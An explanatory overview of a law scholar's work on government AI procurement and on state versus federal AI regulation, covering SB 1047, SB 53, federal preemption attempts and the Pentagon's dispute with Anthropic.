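The government has adopted measures similar to two of Rubenstein's proposals, though there is no evidence that it did so because of him. Agencies began listing their uses of AI under an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2020, the month Rubenstein's report came out. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, later found that many questions about how the government buys AI remained open. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to assess the effects of high-impact AI before using it, whereas Rubenstein had proposed that they do so before buying it.

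His third proposal, to make ethics part of choosing a vendor, has fared worse. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make its AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and told it to use models without vendor policies that might limit lawful military applications. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, then drafted a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing work because of a vendor's policies. Tillipman (2026), a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, described both changes in *Military AI Policy by Contract*.

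The policy led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk in February, and Trump told every agency to stop using its products. Anthropic sued. Its rival OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the declaration and announced changes to the terms days later, after a public backlash.

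Tillipman argues that contracts are a poor way to govern such uses of AI. They bind only the parties that sign them, and companies and officials can negotiate and rewrite them without public debate. A contractor that objects to how the government uses its product usually has to keep working and seek money later. She wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions.

Her criticism applies only partly to Rubenstein, who proposed public rules for all purchases rather than private deals with single companies. But his reforms would depend largely on procurement regulations, which a later administration can rewrite. Tillipman reports that the current administration is cutting back requirements that are not based in statute from the main rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation. That regulation also does not cover the type of agreement the Pentagon made with Anthropic in 2025, so reforms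 written into the regulation would not have applied to that agreement.

The Anthropic dispute also exposes a tension in Rubenstein's position. He did not want vendors to make value-laden choices for the government, and an "any lawful use" contract term takes some of those choices away from them. But he also expected the government to set its own ethical standards, and Hegseth's memo treats such requirements mainly as obstacles to speed. Rubenstein's argument in *Supremacy, Inc.* is closer to Tillipman's view. He objected there that federal contracts can displace state law without the openness and deliberation of lawmaking.

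## Who should regulate AI, the states or Washington

Procurement rules affect AI only when the government is the buyer. Rubenstein's later work is about whether Congress or the states should regulate the rest of the market. His CV lists talks on AI in 2022 and 2023, including one at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit known for its 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He presented drafts of a long article to constitutional law scholars in 2024 and to an AI roundtable in 2025. The *Arizona Law Review* published it that year as *Federalism & Algorithms*.

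The article is about what he calls *AI federalism*, the division of AI policymaking between federal and state institutions. In 2023 and 2024 Congress considered more than 120 AI bills and held more than 100 hearings, but it passed no law regulating AI in the private market. State legislators considered about 700 AI bills in 2024 alone and enacted more than 100, though most of those dealt with matters such as research funding and the government's own use of AI. Rubenstein thinks a single national policy would require Americans to agree on what AI policy is for. He sees no such agreement, so he wants power over AI to stay divided until there is one.

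### Three models of AI federalism

In *Federalism & Algorithms*, Rubenstein describes three possible arrangements. One, *AI federalism by default*, is roughly the present arrangement, in which Congress does little, states fill the gaps and courts settle the conflicts. Federal agencies cannot easily step in, because the Supreme Court no longer defers to their readings of unclear statutes and demands clear permission from Congress on major questions. Agencies can issue voluntary guidance, but it does not preempt state law.

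Rubenstein therefore warns companies that if they persuade a court to strike down a federal safety rule, they may then face a stricter state rule that the federal one would have displaced. This warning follows from his older work on administrative preemption, though here he works within the Court's existing doctrine.

States also face the *Dormant Commerce Clause*, the court-made rule that they may not discriminate against or excessively burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has not acted. AI companies sell across the country, so almost any state AI law affects business elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged a California ban on selling meat from cruelly confined pigs, arguing that the cost would fall on farms in other states. The Supreme Court held that effects outside California were not enough to invalidate the law. Rubenstein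 thinks the same reasoning protects a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required companies doing business in the state to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination.

He is less sure about a second test, under which courts can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Some justices in the pork case wanted to drop this test, but they lacked a majority, so a costly AI law aimed at a speculative danger could still fail it.

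Under *AI federalism by design*, Congress decides how to share the work of regulating AI with the states. It could preempt state law, but Rubenstein is more interested in programs that states help run. Congress could set minimum safety standards and let states go further, or let state attorneys general enforce a federal AI statute. It could also pay for state "sandboxes", in which companies test products under supervision, and pool the results. Congress cannot order states to take part, but it can offer them money or provide that federal rules will apply in any state that declines. Rubenstein expects small programs before large ones, because the politics that have kept Congress from regulating AI would also shape any partnership with the states.

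He prefers *dynamic AI federalism*, which mixes the other two models. States regulate alongside federal programs and sometimes dissent within them, and both levels of government keep revising their rules. He suggests expiry dates for some regulations, mandatory reviews and rapid-response teams for new problems. He favors this model mainly because AI will keep changing, so a fixed national policy could lock in the choices of one moment or one president. He also thinks conflict is useful, because industry has a reason to compromise in Congress when states are passing laws it dislikes.

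"Nothing here presumes that states will get it right," Rubenstein writes, and he lists several drawbacks of state regulation. Differing laws are expensive to follow, especially for startups, which may help the largest companies. He cites a report that an insurer dropped an AI tool rather than comply with conflicting rules in three states. States with less money and expertise may protect their residents less well, and the strictest state may end up setting the rule for everyone.

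Rubenstein responds to the complaint about a patchwork of state laws partly by arguing that there are not really fifty separate regimes, because interest groups spread model bills and policies tend to follow party lines. If so, there are also far fewer than fifty experiments to learn from, which weakens his own case. The dynamic model also lacks a test for when Congress has learned enough to act. It seems best suited to harms that legislators can observe and correct, such as biased hiring software. It works less well for catastrophic risks, because one state's mistake could hurt people everywhere before anyone could revise the law.

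### California's SB 1047

Rubenstein tests his ideas on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill about the most powerful AI models. It would have required their developers to reduce the risk of "critical harm", such as damage of more than $500 million, and made them potentially liable if such harm occurred. It also provided for state oversight and protected whistleblowers. It exempted small companies and academics, did not require state approval before a model's release and gave private citizens no right to sue.

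Several leading AI companies opposed the bill, arguing that AI safety was a national security matter and belonged to the federal government. Members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it too. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied that California had to act because Congress was gridlocked. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 as premature, but he agreed with Wiener that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing.

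A year later, after further study, Newsom signed a weaker law, SB 53. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 kept whistleblower protections but dropped the duty to take reasonable care, so it mostly requires disclosure.

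Rubenstein counts SB 1047 as a success for federalism, although it never became law. Because the bill had a real chance of being enacted, people had to argue about who should pay for a disaster and whether ordinary liability law was enough. It also showed that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google opposed binding rules for their most advanced models after voicing support for government oversight in Washington. New York's legislature passed its own bill on large models in 2025.

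That account of the bill's influence is fair, but it does not show that the process produced good policy. Supporters of SB 1047 could say that industry pressure removed its most important duty, while opponents could say that one state nearly set the terms for a national industry. Rubenstein considers the bill a hard case and does not claim to know how a court would treat it. When a federal statute is unclear, courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law, especially on subjects that states have traditionally regulated. States have traditionally protected their residents from disaster, but a law on the most powerful models would also affect the whole nation.

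### Three federal moves against state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. A week later, Rubenstein argued in Just Security that the ban was probably unconstitutional. Congress can regulate private companies and displace state laws that conflict with federal law, but it cannot give orders to state legislatures. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting, because the law regulated states rather than private conduct. Congress could stop states from regulating airline fares because it had given airlines a federal right to set their own. The AI ban gave companies no such right and was not part of a wider federal scheme.

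This objection is strong against the 2025 text but would not apply to a better-drafted law. Rubenstein accepts that Congress could regulate AI companies, or give them an explicit right to do certain things, and preempt state law on that basis. His policy objection would remain. The 2025 ban covered AI in every field, from schools to policing, and might have kept states from applying ordinary negligence law when AI caused harm.

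Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the proposed ban on state AI regulation as a condition on federal technology funding. Forty state attorneys general, 260 state legislators and the Republican Governors Association opposed the proposal, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Three weeks later the White House tried a similar approach without Congress. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the federal budget office to restrict AI-related funding for states with "burdensome" AI regulations. Rubenstein objected that conditions on federal grants must be clear, and the plan never defined "burdensome". Conditions must also relate to the purpose of the grant, whereas the plan could have affected money for research, education or policing. And the power to spend belongs to Congress, which had just refused to do much the same thing. He thinks that refusal leaves no doubt about what Congress wanted.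 Courts are often wary of drawing conclusions from failed bills, but his argument about the spending power does not depend on the refusal, since a president needs authority from Congress to add such conditions.

In the third move, the White House sent Congress a four-page framework on March 20, 2026, and asked it to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". The framework would leave some matters to the states, including zoning for AI infrastructure and their own purchases of AI, according to the National Law Review. Rubenstein made three main objections to it in *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, published in Just Security.

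Rubenstein began with "undue burden", a term from Dormant Commerce Clause cases, in which courts weigh a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its benefits to the state. The framework includes only the burdens on AI, so a law could fail merely because it slowed the use of AI, however much good it did. Under the framework, states also should not unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. Rubenstein offered pricing as a counterexample. A landlord may lawfully set a rent, but when competing landlords feed private data into the same software, it can coordinate their rents at a speed and scale that older competition law did not anticipate.

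He also opposed sparing only *generally applicable* laws, meaning those that do not single out AI, such as ordinary negligence law. Some states require employers to check automated hiring tools for bias. This requirement applies a general ban on discrimination, but its text is about automated tools, and the framework does not specify whether the purpose or the text determines if a law is generally applicable. Rubenstein also suspects a deeper problem, saying that the industry tells legislators existing law is sufficient, then tells courts it does not cover AI. In lawsuits over suicides and violence linked to chatbots, for instance, developers have argued that a chatbot is a service and so falls outside product liability law. They have also denied owing a duty of care to people who use chatbots for therapy.

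Rubenstein's last objection was to the framework's bar on any state regulation of AI development. The stated grounds for the bar are that development is "inherently interstate" and affects foreign policy and national security. Rubenstein replied that these are reasons for Congress to act and do not show that states may not regulate development. Many harms begin with choices made in development, and state law has long held manufacturers responsible for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely. The framework would also protect developers from penalties for what third parties do with their models. Rubenstein doubts that courts could separate development from use. If a state required an audit of training data before a model's release, the requirement could count as regulating either one.

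Congress could answer much of the first two objections by defining its terms, since the framework was only an outline. Better drafting would not resolve the third objection, because the two sides disagree about who should be responsible for a model's design. Rubenstein's broader complaint was that the framework would have taken power from the states and offered little in return. The only duties it would have imposed on developers concerned protecting children.

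### The case for national rules

The policy writer Dean Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in June 2024 that Congress should preempt state AI safety laws. They distinguish between regulating AI models and regulating their uses, and would keep states from doing the first. The distinction is appealing because a state's rule about AI in its hospitals mostly affects that state, while a rule about how to build a model affects everyone who uses it. Rubenstein discussed the issue with both men on a Lawfare podcast in 2025. His published reply is the one he gave the White House, that the line between a model and its uses is too hard to draw and that many harms begin with the model, which states could not regulate. But hard cases do not make the distinction useless, and SB 1047 was plainly about models.

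In May 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period" during which no level of government would make new AI rules. Rubenstein traces the ten-year ban to this idea. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, also supported such a pause. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee in 2025, Frazier argued that the most advanced models should be a federal matter because of threats to national security and economic stability. He also drew on the Founders' complaints about the weak national government that preceded the Constitution.

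In reply to the learning-period argument, Rubenstein doubts that Congress would become wiser during a ten-year pause on state laws. He thinks it would learn more by watching which state laws work. This is persuasive against a ban that blocks state laws without replacing them. It is less persuasive against Frazier's point about security, because Congress cannot learn much from state experiments about threats that only the federal government has the intelligence to assess.

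### Federal preemption in December 2026

Congress has not passed a general ban on state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and encouraged agencies to consider withholding funds. The department announced a task force to bring these challenges in January. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* describes the order as at odds with how the legal doctrine has developed. LawAI, a legal research group, noted in response to a draft of the order that a president generally cannot preempt state law alone.

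The most developed proposal in Congress is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. It would bar states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Unlike the White House framework, it would also impose duties on the leading developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists requirements to disclose information about advanced models and report serious safety incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and a role for independent organizations that verify safety. The draft would displace a new California law, probably SB 53, and drew opposition from industry, labor and civil society groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The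 pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

Charlie Bullock takes a middle position in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He calls the draft the best federal plan yet for the safety of advanced AI, but thinks its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written, and he wants Congress to fix it. Rubenstein does not appear to have answered him, but their views may be similar. The draft avoids two of Rubenstein's complaints about earlier proposals, since it would regulate companies directly and give the public something in return for the state laws it displaced. But it still depends on separating development from use, which Rubenstein thinks courts cannot do reliably.

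The November 2026 elections have changed the politics of AI regulation. Londono (2026) reports in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, that members of the incoming Congress want what he calls heavy-handed regulation, but the president prefers a light touch and could veto any bill. The president could agree to sign a bill only if it preempts state AI laws.

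Rubenstein's newest article for Just Security, *The Myth of Inevitability*, came out on November 23. According to its summary, unless Congress acts, states have a political opening and "a moral duty" to protect their citizens (Rubenstein, 2026). That goes further than *Federalism & Algorithms*, which defended states that wanted to regulate AI but did not say that they must. Nine days after Rubenstein's article, Just Security published the opposite view. *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* argues that Congress, not the states, must act now because AI is central to national security and foreign relations (Arnold and Amdur, 2026).

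### Work in Kansas

Rubenstein's CV also lists testimony on the risks of chatbots to legislators in Kansas, his own state. Chatbots are one of the subjects he uses to argue that general laws may not be enough. He also sits on the Kansas courts' AI committee and advises university administrators and policymakers at all levels of government, according to his Just Security profile.

His next article is "AI Culture Wars: Who Decides?". "Who Decides?" is also a heading in *Federalism & Algorithms*, where he calls the question arguably the most critical in AI regulation, because the choice of institution affects whose interests count and how fast the rules can change.
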